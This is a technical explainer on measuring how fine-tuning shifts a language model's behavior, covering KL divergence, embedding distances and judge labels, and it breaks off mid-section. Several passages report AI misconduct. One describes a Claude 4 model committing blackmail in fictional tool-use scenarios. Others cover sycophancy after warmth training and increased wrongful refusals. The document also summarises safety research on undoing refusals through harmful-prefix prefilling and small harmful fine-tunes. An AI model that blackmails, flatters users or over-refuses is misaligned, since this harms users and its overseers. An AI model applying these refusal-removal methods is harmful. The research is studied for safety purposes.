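# Choosing the space in which to measure how fine-tuning changes a language model's behavior

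## What it means to measure a change in behavior

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model, usually on far less text than was used to train it originally. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into a chat assistant, and their customers use it to fit an assistant to a trade or a house style. Fine-tuning changes how the model answers some prompts. The size of the change depends on whether one compares the probabilities of the words, the positions of the answers in a space learned by a second model, a reader's judgments, or test scores. Two fine-tunes can rank in one order by one of these measures and in the opposite order by another.

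We always measure change from the base model, which is the model before the fine-tuning under study, even if it had already been trained to chat. Behavioral drift is the distance between the base model's behavior and the fine-tuned model's behavior, on specified prompts and in a specified measurement space. The measurement space is the form we convert responses into before comparing them.

### The response distribution

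Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software around the model picks one token, appends it and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt make up the model's response distribution. Fine-tuning changes this distribution, and each answer is one sample from it.

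A model's answers to the same prompt vary even when the model is unchanged. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent identical prompts to two small models twenty or thirty times each. At a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how readily a model picks tokens other than the most probable one), about 99% of runs gave an answer not seen before. At temperature 0, where the answers should be identical, the number of distinct answers was still 24% of the number of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. So an answer from before a fine-tune and one from after it can differ for reasons unrelated to the fine-tune. A measure's noise floor is the distance it reports between two samples from the same unchanged model.

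The choice of prompts matters as much. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies how far a model's language moves from human language. It defines this drift as an expected KL divergence over a stated distribution of prompts, because the model does not control what people ask it. KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the probabilities that two models give to text drawn from one of them, and it is zero only if the models give the same probabilities. A model can drift very little on arithmetic and a lot on immigration policy, so a drift figure is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used.

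### What fine-tuning does to the distribution

Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a vast body of text, then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For SFT, they collect prompts $x$ with good responses $y$ and adjust the model to minimize $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ on those pairs, which raises the probability of the demonstrated responses at the expense of others. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) gives a simple example. Asked for the capital of France, a model with only pretraining is likely to continue with another question, such as one about the capital of Germany. After SFT, it answers "Paris". The model already encoded this fact before SFT, which moved probability from further questions to the answer.

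Preference optimization comes next, and works from pairs of responses of which someone has preferred one. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, compare three algorithms for it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a separate reward model $r$ on the preferences and then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

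where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model at the start of this stage and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model: it pushes up the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. SimPO drops the reference as well and asks only that the preferred response beat the other by a fixed margin, after a correction for length. One consequence for measurement is that a small KL divergence after PPO is partly the developer's own doing, since the objective penalizes that very quantity.

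Much of the change these stages make to a model's probabilities concerns style. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), the token changes that move a model toward its aligned version mostly affect words that organize an answer, such as an opening "To find". *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which a large pretrained model, Llama-3-70B, wrote most of each answer and a small chat model supplied a single word wherever the large model's prediction was uncertain. Those few words narrowed the large model's distribution toward that of an aligned model. The training method also affects how much changes. *The Imitation Game* (2026) found that GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, displaced far fewer of the base model's top-ranked tokens than SFT did.

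Fine-tuning can change more than a model's surface style. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that a fine-tuned model is not a neutral core under a removable filter, because fine-tuning updates the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge, and pretraining data already carry norms of their own. Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT did most to set their models' stances, although nobody had collected the SFT data for that purpose. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Training on the synthetic instruction set Alpaca instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Preference optimization on standard datasets then changed the models' stances little, apparently because the preferred and rejected responses in those datasets differ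 mostly in tone, length and writing style. When they built pairs that disagreed in stance, DPO shifted the models' stances substantially, but PPO at its usual setting still did not.

A team at Google DeepMind reached a similar result for safety. It applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and the resulting models scored much like the production versions on tests of refusal, cheating and misaligned choices. The team does not extend the finding to other model families.

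### Four measurement spaces

In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) describe an embedding-based comparison in terms that also apply to the other spaces. The method takes each model's distribution of responses to a prompt, applies a function to every response, and compares the resulting distributions, so the choice of function determines which differences are preserved.

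With token probabilities, the function leaves the response unchanged, so every difference counts, including those nobody cares about. Replacing "Sure" with "Certainly" can count as much as replacing "yes" with "no". *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) adjusts the probabilities before computing KL divergence so that filler words don't dominate the result. The pretrained model had given words like "the" a much higher probability as the first token of an answer than the fine-tuned models did.

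An embedding is a vector that a separate trained model, the encoder, assigns to a text, so that texts it treats as similar lie close together. Qiao and colleagues turned the answers of 32 models to 10,000 prompts into vectors of 4,096 numbers and averaged the distances between answers to the same prompt. The method needs only text, so it works on models whose weights and probabilities are secret. Embedding brings paraphrases closer together, but which other texts end up close depends on the encoder's training.

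Judgments reduce a response to a label, such as support/neutral/oppose or refusal/compliance. A person or a judge model (a language model or classifier) assigns the label, which omits anything the labelling instructions don't cover. Task outcomes are even coarser, because a checker records only whether the answer was right or the task was completed. Qiao and colleagues object to using benchmark scores to describe behavior because two models with equal scores may answer quite differently.

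A function that labels or scores responses can give different responses the same value, but it always gives identical responses the same value. On a fixed set of prompts, a real change in labels or scores therefore implies a change in the response distribution, but the distribution can change while the labels or scores stay the same. *SemanticFold* (2026) gives an example from a compressed model rather than a fine-tuned one. Its method shortens the sequence that a model processes internally, and one variant reduced the mean KL divergence from the original model from 1.404 to 0.527 over 450 prompts. Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 3.1 to a gain of 6.2, so the variant's token probabilities were much closer to the original's without a clear change in accuracy.

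### Which changes bear on values

Most people who ask how far a model has drifted want to know about value-relevant changes, which are changes in the stances a model takes, in what it refuses, or in whose interests it serves, rather than in wording, length or format. A change can be value-relevant whether or not the training aimed at it. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise looks for alignment-relevant differences from the source model that need not be the ones the training aimed at. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, for example, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took models already trained in compassion for animals and trained them further on either helpfulness or coding data. The coding-trained models scored 32 percentage points higher than the helpfulness-trained models on an English test of that compassion, though neither dataset was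 about animals.

The definition is contestable because its parts can change separately. A model's refusals can change while its internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests stays intact. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary data, such as general instructions and school mathematics, to produce 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. One Llama model began to plan a bank robbery on request after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but still refused when trained on 1,600 mathematics problems instead. A simple classifier, fitted to each base model's internal states and then frozen, still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions when it read the state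 at the end of the request. The 84 models therefore changed their values if values lie in conduct, but arguably not if values lie in what a model distinguishes. Cao and colleagues caution, however, that the classifier shows only that the internal states contain this distinction, not that the model uses it.

A model can also change which users it answers while its average stance hardly changes. Timoneda ran the same scripted conversations about abortion, in which users had revealed different politics, with two releases of xAI's assistant, Grok 3 and Grok 4.3. These are two products, and outsiders do not know what training separates them. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), with refusals counted as 5, the releases averaged 5.10 and 4.72. But when they took a position, Grok 3 shifted toward the views of both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 shifted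 only toward those of conservatives, whom it also answered more often.

A model's stated values are also a poor guide to its behavior. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that instruction-tuned models rate themselves as more open and agreeable on questionnaires than their pretrained counterparts do. But only about 24% of the associations between these self-reports and task behavior were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that human studies predict, about what chance would give. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) asked models which values should guide a piece of advice, then had them write it. GPT-4o's agreement score was 0.45, on a scale where random labels score 0.30 and perfect agreement scores 1. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences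 inferred from a model's choices described its later actions substantially better than its stated preferences did.

A model's behavior in chat can also differ from its behavior with tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's alignment training for Claude 4 consisted mostly of chat and had been enough for chat, but did not stop the model from committing blackmail in fictional scenarios where it could act through tools. Training on chat can still change behavior with tools, since a small set of chats in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas later brought that misconduct to zero. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that safety gains in tool-using agents survived later helpfulness training, whereas studies of chat mostly find that refusals weaken. These findings concern different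 behaviors, because safety in chat meant declining harmful requests, while in the agent tests it mostly meant carrying out legitimate requests without causing damage.

Values are also hard to separate from style. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a fine-tune that raised a score for political even-handedness from 82% to 98% and cut refusals from 4% to 0%. The rate at which the model volunteered opposing views rose from 39% to 43%, and the paper treats that rate as the developer's stylistic choice. A reader who thinks a fair adviser mentions the other side would consider it a matter of values. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for a warm tone also made models more sycophantic, and it increased refusals in some cases and reduced them in others. Refusals fell from 633 to 50 for a 70-billion-parameter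 Llama model on a set of medical questions, but rose from 94 to 261 for Mistral-small on questions about common misconceptions.

### A worked example with four answers

An invented example shows how much the choice of space matters. A model is asked whether a city should ban cars from its center, and it can give only four answers: support or opposition, each in plain prose or bullet points. The base model supports the ban with probability 0.8 and uses plain prose with probability 0.9, and its stance and style are independent. Tune A reverses only the style, lowering the probability of plain prose to 0.1. Tune B reverses only the stance, lowering the probability of support to 0.2.

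| Answer | Base model | Tune A | Tune B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, plain | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Support, bulleted | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Oppose, plain | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Oppose, bulleted | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Take token probabilities first. The KL divergence from tuned to base model is the sum, over the four answers, of the tuned probability times the logarithm of tuned over base. Because style and stance are independent, the part that did not change drops out:

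$$\text{A: } 0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.76 \qquad \text{B: } 0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.2} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.8} \approx 0.83$$

The results are in nats because the logarithms are natural. A comes out larger only because the base model assigned a higher probability to its style than to its opinion. If both probabilities had been 0.8, the two results would be equal.

Suppose an encoder has two axes, coding style as +1 or −1 and stance as +0.2 or −0.2. The base model's mean style coordinate is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and under A it becomes −0.8, a change of 1.6. Its mean stance coordinate is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12, and under B it becomes −0.12, a change of 0.24. A judge who labels only stance finds no change under A and a change of 0.6 under B in the share of responses taking each stance. Measuring task outcomes requires other prompts, since this one has no correct answer.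 Suppose accuracy on an unrelated task doesn't change under either A or B.

| What one measures | Tune A | Tune B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from tuned to base model (nats) | 1.76 | 0.83 |
| Move of the mean embedding | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| Change in the probability of support | 0 | 0.6 |
| Change in accuracy on an unrelated task | 0 | 0 |

The rows have different units, so only comparisons along a row make sense. A is the larger change by the first two measures, B is the only change by the third, and neither is a change by the fourth. The choice of space decides which tune counts as larger, even when the formula stays the same. KL divergence ranks A above B on whole answers, but on the stance labels alone it gives 0 for A and 0.83 for B. The encoder's weights matter just as much, since an encoder that coded stance with values beyond ±1.33 would rank B above A.

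Sampling makes the stance change even harder to find in this embedding. Qiao and colleagues point out that the average distance between individual responses differs from the distance between means. If we draw one answer from each model and average the distance over many draws, A is 1.67 from the base model and B is 0.59. Two draws from the base model are already 0.47 apart on average, so the complete reversal of opinion in B adds only 0.12 to the distance that sampling alone produces.

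## Distance in token likelihood

The usual measure of distance between token probabilities is KL divergence, which the worked example applied to four possible answers. For free text it runs over every possible response to a prompt $x$:

$$D(\pi_{\text{tuned}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{tuned}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

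Here the average is over responses that the fine-tuned model writes. Since the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, the logarithm turns the comparison into a sum:

$$D(\pi_{\text{tuned}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{tuned}}}\left[\sum_t D\big(\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Each term in the sum compares the two models' probabilities for the next token given the same preceding tokens. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the KL divergence per token.

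The two directions give different answers. Suppose the base model answers some request harmfully 0.1% of the time and the fine-tuned model does so 5% of the time, and nothing else changes. From tuned to base, the divergence is

$$0.05 \ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.001} + 0.95 \ln\tfrac{0.95}{0.999} \approx 0.148 \text{ nats}$$

The KL divergence from base to tuned is only 0.046. The divergence from tuned to base weights each response by how often the fine-tuned model gives it, so it is more sensitive to behavior that fine-tuning added. The base-to-tuned divergence is more sensitive to behavior that fine-tuning removed. If the fine-tuned model never gives an answer that the base model gave half the time, the base-to-tuned divergence is infinite, while the tuned-to-base divergence can be as low as 0.69. Some papers average the two.

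### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so researchers estimate the average from a sample. The fine-tuned model writes one response $y_s$ to each of $N$ prompts $x_s$, both models score the same text, and the estimate is the mean log-ratio:

$$\hat{D} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_s \mid x_s)}$$

This is a Monte Carlo estimate. It requires both models' probabilities for a given text, so it mostly suits models with public weights.

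The estimate is noisy when the change is rare. In the example above, twenty draws from the fine-tuned model contain no harmful answer 36% of the time. The estimate is then −0.05 nats, although the true divergence is 0.148 and KL divergence cannot be negative. *Better Estimation of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proposes keeping the sampled responses but replacing each sampled token's log-ratio with the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that point, computed over the whole vocabulary. The expected value stays the same, the variance is no higher, and the result cannot be negative. If the model settles at the first token whether to refuse or comply, the change now affects the estimate from every sample, including refusals.

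### Log-likelihoods on fixed text

Sampling becomes expensive with many models, because each one has to score what all the others wrote. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, avoid this by having every model score the same fixed set of prompts and responses. A model then becomes a list of $N$ numbers, its log-likelihood vector, with entries $\ell_{is} = \log \pi_i(y_s \mid x_s)$ for model $i$ and text $s$. Subtracting the model's own mean gives the centered entries $\xi_{is}$, and

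$$D(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi_j) \approx \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} (\xi_{is} - \xi_{js})^2$$

So the KL divergence is roughly half the mean squared difference between centered log-likelihoods.

The derivation is short. Let $p_0$ be the distribution that the fixed responses came from, and let $d_i = \log \pi_i - \log p_0$, which is small if model $i$ is close to $p_0$. Probabilities sum to one, so $\mathbb{E}_0[e^{d_i}] = 1$, where $\mathbb{E}_0$ is an average over texts from $p_0$. Expanding the exponential to second order gives $\mathbb{E}_0[d_i] \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_0[d_i^2]$. Now rewrite the divergence as an average over the same texts and expand again:

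$$D(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi_j) = \mathbb{E}_0\left[e^{d_i}(d_i - d_j)\right] \approx \mathbb{E}_0\left[(1 + d_i)(d_i - d_j)\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_0\left[(d_i - d_j)^2\right]$$

The last step substitutes the expression for $\mathbb{E}_0[d_i]$ and the matching one for $d_j$. The unknown $p_0$ cancels from $d_i - d_j$, which leaves the log-ratio of the two models. When the models are close, the mean of this log-ratio is so small that centering, which subtracts it, does not change the result at this order.

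When the two models are not close, the approximation can be very inaccurate. In the earlier car ban example, with the base model's own answers as the fixed text, the formula gives 0.87 nats for tune A, which reversed the style, and 0.61 for tune B, which reversed the stance. The exact values are 1.76 and 0.83, so the formula ranks the tunes correctly but gives only about half of A's divergence. It is also symmetric in the two models, so it can't distinguish added behavior from removed behavior.

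Oyama and colleagues checked the approximation against Monte Carlo estimates averaged over the two directions. The rank correlation was 0.94 for eight instruction-tuned models and 10,000 prompts, and 0.83 for a more varied set of 24 models and 1,000 prompts. In the varied set, it was 0.91 for pairs from the same family and 0.78 for pairs from different families. The same-family figure is more relevant here because a model and its fine-tune belong to one family, though few of these pairs were a model and its direct fine-tune. The correlation over all pairs fell to 0.71 when the Monte Carlo estimates used only one direction.

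Two practical choices can make a rare change harder to find. Oyama and colleagues clip the lowest 2% of log-likelihoods, which stops a few extreme texts from dominating the distance but could also hide the change when a harmful text goes from nearly impossible to merely unlikely. They also show that, for a fixed total number of responses, sampling error is smallest with one response to each of many prompts. This works well for estimating an average over prompts, but it leaves the divergence on any single prompt poorly measured.

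A variant of the method subtracts the log-likelihood that the model gives the same response when the prompt is empty, leaving how much the prompt raised the response's log-likelihood. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the instruction set Tulu 3 raised the mean of this quantity from 78.5 to 84.3 on Tulu 3 texts and lowered it from 52.9 to 46.7 on another instruction set. Two other models trained on Tulu 3 data changed in the same directions, but a model trained on the second set barely changed on either. The subtraction should cancel habits of phrasing that appear whatever the prompt is, but it would not cancel a style that the model adopts only for certain questions.

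### How large the numbers usually are

A KL figure means little without something to compare it to. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) applied the log-likelihood method to 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large public training corpus, and divided the results by the passages' average length of 972 bytes.

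| Pair of models | Median KL (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Consecutive checkpoints late in pretraining, 1,000 steps apart | 0.011 |
| Same model trained from different random seeds | 0.12 |
| A model and its fine-tune (66 pairs) | 0.40 |
| A model and its 8-bit compressed version | 0.44 |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 |

By this measure, a typical fine-tune is closer to its base model than two random models of the same type are to each other. But the mean distance for fine-tunes is 1.5, nearly four times the median, so a few of them moved very far.

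The fourth row covers quantized models, whose weights are stored with fewer bits. Quantization is meant to preserve a model's behavior, yet its median divergence is slightly higher than that of fine-tuning, which is meant to change behavior. The changes from quantization were nearly parallel within a model type, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 among eight Llama 2 models. A change of 0.4 bits per byte could therefore come from a new persona or from rounding that shifts every model of that type in nearly the same way.

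These numbers are more useful for comparing distances between models than as literal divergences. A KL of 0.40 bits per byte is about 270 nats per passage. By the formula above, the standard deviation of the two models' log-ratio across passages is then about 23 nats, whereas the derivation assumed values well below 1. The texts are also passages from a corpus rather than responses to prompts. Kishino and colleagues found that a fresh random sample from the same corpus gave almost the same distances (correlation 0.99), but they did not test other kinds of text. A fine-tune that changes only how a model answers questions about immigration could leave its likelihoods on the Pile almost unchanged.

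Distance between weights is a poor substitute for distance between log-likelihood vectors, because the weights can keep moving while the model's probabilities barely change. In the late pretraining of the Pythia models, a public series with many saved checkpoints, Kishino and colleagues found that the squared distance between weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the squared distance between log-likelihood vectors grew only as about the 0.2 power of that number.

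### What a small KL guarantees

The strongest argument for KL is a guarantee that no other measurement space provides. Take any function $f$ that turns a response into something else, such as a judge's label, an embedding or a test score. The data-processing inequality states that

$$D\big(f(\pi_{\text{tuned}}) \,\|\, f(\pi_{\text{base}})\big) \le D(\pi_{\text{tuned}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

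where $f(\pi)$ is the distribution of the results. The reason is easiest to see with labels. The full divergence is the divergence between the label frequencies plus the average divergence among responses with the same label, and neither part is negative. In the car-ban example, all 1.76 nats of tune A lie among responses with the same stance, and all 0.83 nats of tune B lie between stances. So if two models' full texts have a small KL divergence, no reader, encoder or judge can find a larger one in those texts.

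Pinsker's inequality converts this into probabilities. For any event $E$, such as "the response refuses" or "the response supports the ban",

$$\left|\pi_{\text{tuned}}(E) - \pi_{\text{base}}(E)\right| \le \sqrt{D(\pi_{\text{tuned}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})/2}$$

Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, use a bound of this kind to argue that drift from the base model should predict forgetting, since the average of any score between 0 and 1 can change no more than the response distribution does. The bound is attractive for safety because it covers events that nobody has thought to test for. But it is useful only when the total KL is very small, and KL grows with the length of the response.

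| Total KL (nats) | KL per token over 200 tokens | Largest change in any probability that Pinsker allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.000025 | 5 points |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | 10 points |
| 0.148 | 0.00074 | 27 points |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 50 points |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100 points |

Even a per-token KL of 0.01 adds up to 2 nats over 200 tokens, and at that point the bound from Pinsker's inequality no longer rules anything out. The inequality is somewhat loose here, but a sharper one would not help much. Making an answer certain when the base model gives it with probability $q$ requires a KL of at least $-\ln q$ nats, so 2 nats are enough to raise an answer's probability from 13.5% to 100%.

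In the third row, the harmful answer rises from 0.1% to 5%. This fifty-fold increase can add as little as 0.148 nats to the total distance, or less than 0.001 per token over 200 tokens, if the fine-tuned model keeps the base model's relative probabilities within the harmful answers and within the harmless ones. A change of wording across the whole response could easily add more. Even tune B's reversal of opinion, from 80% support to 20%, would add only about 0.004 nats per token in a 200-token answer.

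Averaging over prompts weakens the guarantee further. A mean KL of 0.005 nats over 1,000 prompts limits the average change in probability to 5 percentage points, but the same mean can result from 5 nats on a single prompt and none on the others. On that prompt, 5 nats can turn an answer with a probability of 0.7% into a certainty. A low average KL is therefore much stronger evidence about typical behavior on the tested prompts than about behavior on one dangerous request among them.

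### Where in the response the divergence sits

A per-token average also hides which tokens changed. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their pretrained base models. They used a version of GPT-3.5 whose safeguards they had removed to generate harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, then computed the KL divergence between the chat and base models at each token position in those answers. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. They call this shallow safety alignment because safety training mainly changes how a response begins.

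A second experiment shows why so little change is enough. The pretrained Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the same opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. A pretrained model already keeps refusing once its response opens with a refusal, so safety training only has to supply the opening. Conversely, when Qi and colleagues started the chat models' responses with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer.

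Fine-tuning can undo the opening of a refusal just as easily. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and to 87.9% after six. The fine-tuned model's divergence from the original chat model was again largest at the first tokens. Qi and colleagues suggest that shallow alignment also helps to explain why harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, as it did in most of the models that Cao and colleagues trained.

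Qi and colleagues computed the first result on harmful answers that the chat model would almost never write. The standard KL divergence averages over a model's own responses, so the model's behavior after a harmful opening barely affects it. Two chat models could have nearly the same KL from the pretrained model even if only one of them recovers from a forced harmful opening. Finding that difference requires scoring both models on responses with such openings.

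Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain the concentration through the training gradient. The SFT loss on a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the correct token, and its derivative with respect to that token's score before normalization is $p - 1$. If the pretrained model already gives the next word of a refusal a probability of 0.99, the gradient there is close to zero. The gradient is concentrated mostly on the first words, which the pretrained model did not expect. They prove this for probabilities close to 1 and extend it to DPO. Their measurements on two Llama models support a weaker version of the claim. The probability of the next word rises steeply after the first few positions, but the levels they discuss are around 0.5, where the gradient is smaller than at the start but not negligible.

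Other work looks at which tokens diverge. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) ranks tokens by the gap in probability between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its pretrained version on harmful questions, selects the top 50 as "safety tokens", and proposes constraining them during later fine-tuning. *EOPSA* (2026) compares a model in safety training with the teacher it learns from. Safety-related tokens made up 29.0% of those it examined but accounted for 48.3% of the KL, so they diverged a little over twice as much per token as the rest. More than half of the total still came from function words and other stylistic tokens, even though the training was about safety.

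A word like "Sorry" mostly appears at the start of a response, so its KL divergence reflects both the word and its position. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the two effects by subtracting, for each kind of token, the average KL at the positions where it occurs. This leaves the divergence due to the word itself.

Some developers train models so that the change extends beyond the opening words of a refusal. Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, which increased the divergence at later positions and often made the model harder to attack. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, with rewards for assessing the request's safety and for answering consistently with that assessment. When a safety training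 step conflicts with the step for general reasoning, the method removes the conflicting part to protect the model's reasoning ability.

*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead made use of this concentration. Its model first writes a short assessment of the user's intent, then the word "comply" or "refuse", and only then its reply. Training changed mainly the assessment and the decision. On attacks spread over several turns, the average share of safe answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 59.9% to 90.4%, but wrongful refusals on one test also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4%. Forcing the decision to "refuse" gave a safe reply every time, even before training. A divergence confined to a few early tokens therefore suggests weak safety if those tokens are a stock phrase that an attacker can replace, but not if they are a decision that the model reaches from the conversation.

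### Synonyms and opposites

KL compares the probabilities that two models assign to each token, without taking the token's meaning into account. *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na et al., 2026) gives the example of a model naming a small cat in a picture, where a change from "cat" to "kitten" can count as much as a change from "cat" to "table".

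They propose the Wasserstein distance instead, which is the least cost of rearranging one distribution into the other:

$$W(\pi, \pi') = \min_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, c(i,j)$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability moved from token $i$ to token $j$, and $c(i,j)$ is the distance between the two tokens in the model's table of token embeddings. The row and column totals of $P$ must match $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Suppose a base model gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "kitten" and "table" 0.1 each. One fine-tune swaps the probabilities of "cat" and "kitten", and another swaps "cat" and "table". The KL divergence is 1.46 nats in both cases. If "kitten" is 0.2 away from "cat" and "table" is 1 away, the Wasserstein distances are 0.14 and 0.7.

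Calculating the Wasserstein distance exactly over a full vocabulary is too slow, so Na and colleagues smoothed the problem and kept only each token's 512 nearest neighbors and the 128 most probable tokens of each model. This added 2.5% to the training time. They used the distance as a penalty in reinforcement learning, in place of the KL term that keeps a model near its starting point. With GPT-4 as the judge, the Wasserstein version of Gemma-2B beat the KL version in 61% of cases on summaries and 62% on dialogue. With the larger Gemma-7B, it won 53% of cases on summaries. The method is also sensitive to its settings, since halving the number of steps in the approximation cut the win rate on summaries from 61% to 33%.

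These results show that the distance can be a better training penalty, but not that it is a better measure of drift. During training on summaries, the two penalties had a correlation of 0.917, so changes that were large under one were mostly large under the other. The Wasserstein penalty usually penalized changes less, as one would expect if part of the KL came from near-synonyms. Na and colleagues did not test whether the Wasserstein distance separates changes of stance from changes of wording.

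That is doubtful, because words with opposite meanings tend to occur in similar contexts and can therefore have close embeddings too. If "yes" and "no" are 0.1 apart, moving 60% of the probability from one to the other gives a distance of only 0.06, less than half that of the harmless swap of "cat" and "kitten". The distance also works one token at a time, so it doesn't account for differently built sentences that make the same point. Unlike a small KL divergence, a small Wasserstein distance guarantees a small change only in quantities that vary slowly across the embedding space, which may not include the share of "yes" answers.

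## Distance between embedded responses

A distance between embedded responses compares whole responses rather than single tokens. An encoder can place "The city should ban cars" near "Cars have no place in the city", so the distance can stay small under much of the rewording that inflates KL divergence. It also requires only text, so it works on closed models, whereas log-likelihood vectors require token probabilities.

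Distance between embeddings lacks the guarantee that a small KL divergence gives for every function of the text. A small distance limits only differences in what the encoder captures, and reducing many vectors to one number discards some of that information.

### Semantic distance

The simplest method averages cosine similarities. Oyama and colleagues collect $M$ responses from each of two models to each of $N$ prompts, embed them, and scale every vector to length 1, so that the inner product of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. If $e^i_{sm}$ is the embedding of model $i$'s $m$-th response to prompt $s$, the semantic distance is

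$$\text{SemDist}(i,j) = 1 - \frac{1}{NM^2}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\sum_{m,m'=1}^{M}\langle e^i_{sm}, e^j_{sm'}\rangle = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\left(1 - \langle \bar v^i_s, \bar v^j_s\rangle\right)$$

where $\bar v^i_s$ is the mean of model $i$'s embeddings for prompt $s$. The first form pairs every response of one model with every response of the other to the same prompt. The second follows because averaging the inner products gives the same result as taking the inner product of the averages. Semantic distance therefore depends on a model's responses to a prompt only through their mean, and discards everything else about how they vary.

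The distance between embedded responses is usually above zero even when a model is compared with itself. If a model's true mean embedding for a prompt is $\mu$, two independent samples from it are $1 - \|\mu\|^2$ apart on average, which is zero only if all the model's answers have the same embedding. A fine-tuned model can therefore be closer to the base model than the base model is to itself. Suppose an encoder assigns perpendicular unit vectors to two possible answers, and the base model gives the first with probability 0.7. Its mean embedding is (0.7, 0.3), so its distance from itself is 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. A fine-tuned model that always gives the first answer has mean embedding (1, 0), so its distance from the base model is 1 − 0.7 = 0.30.

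Subtracting the average of the two models' self-distances repairs this:

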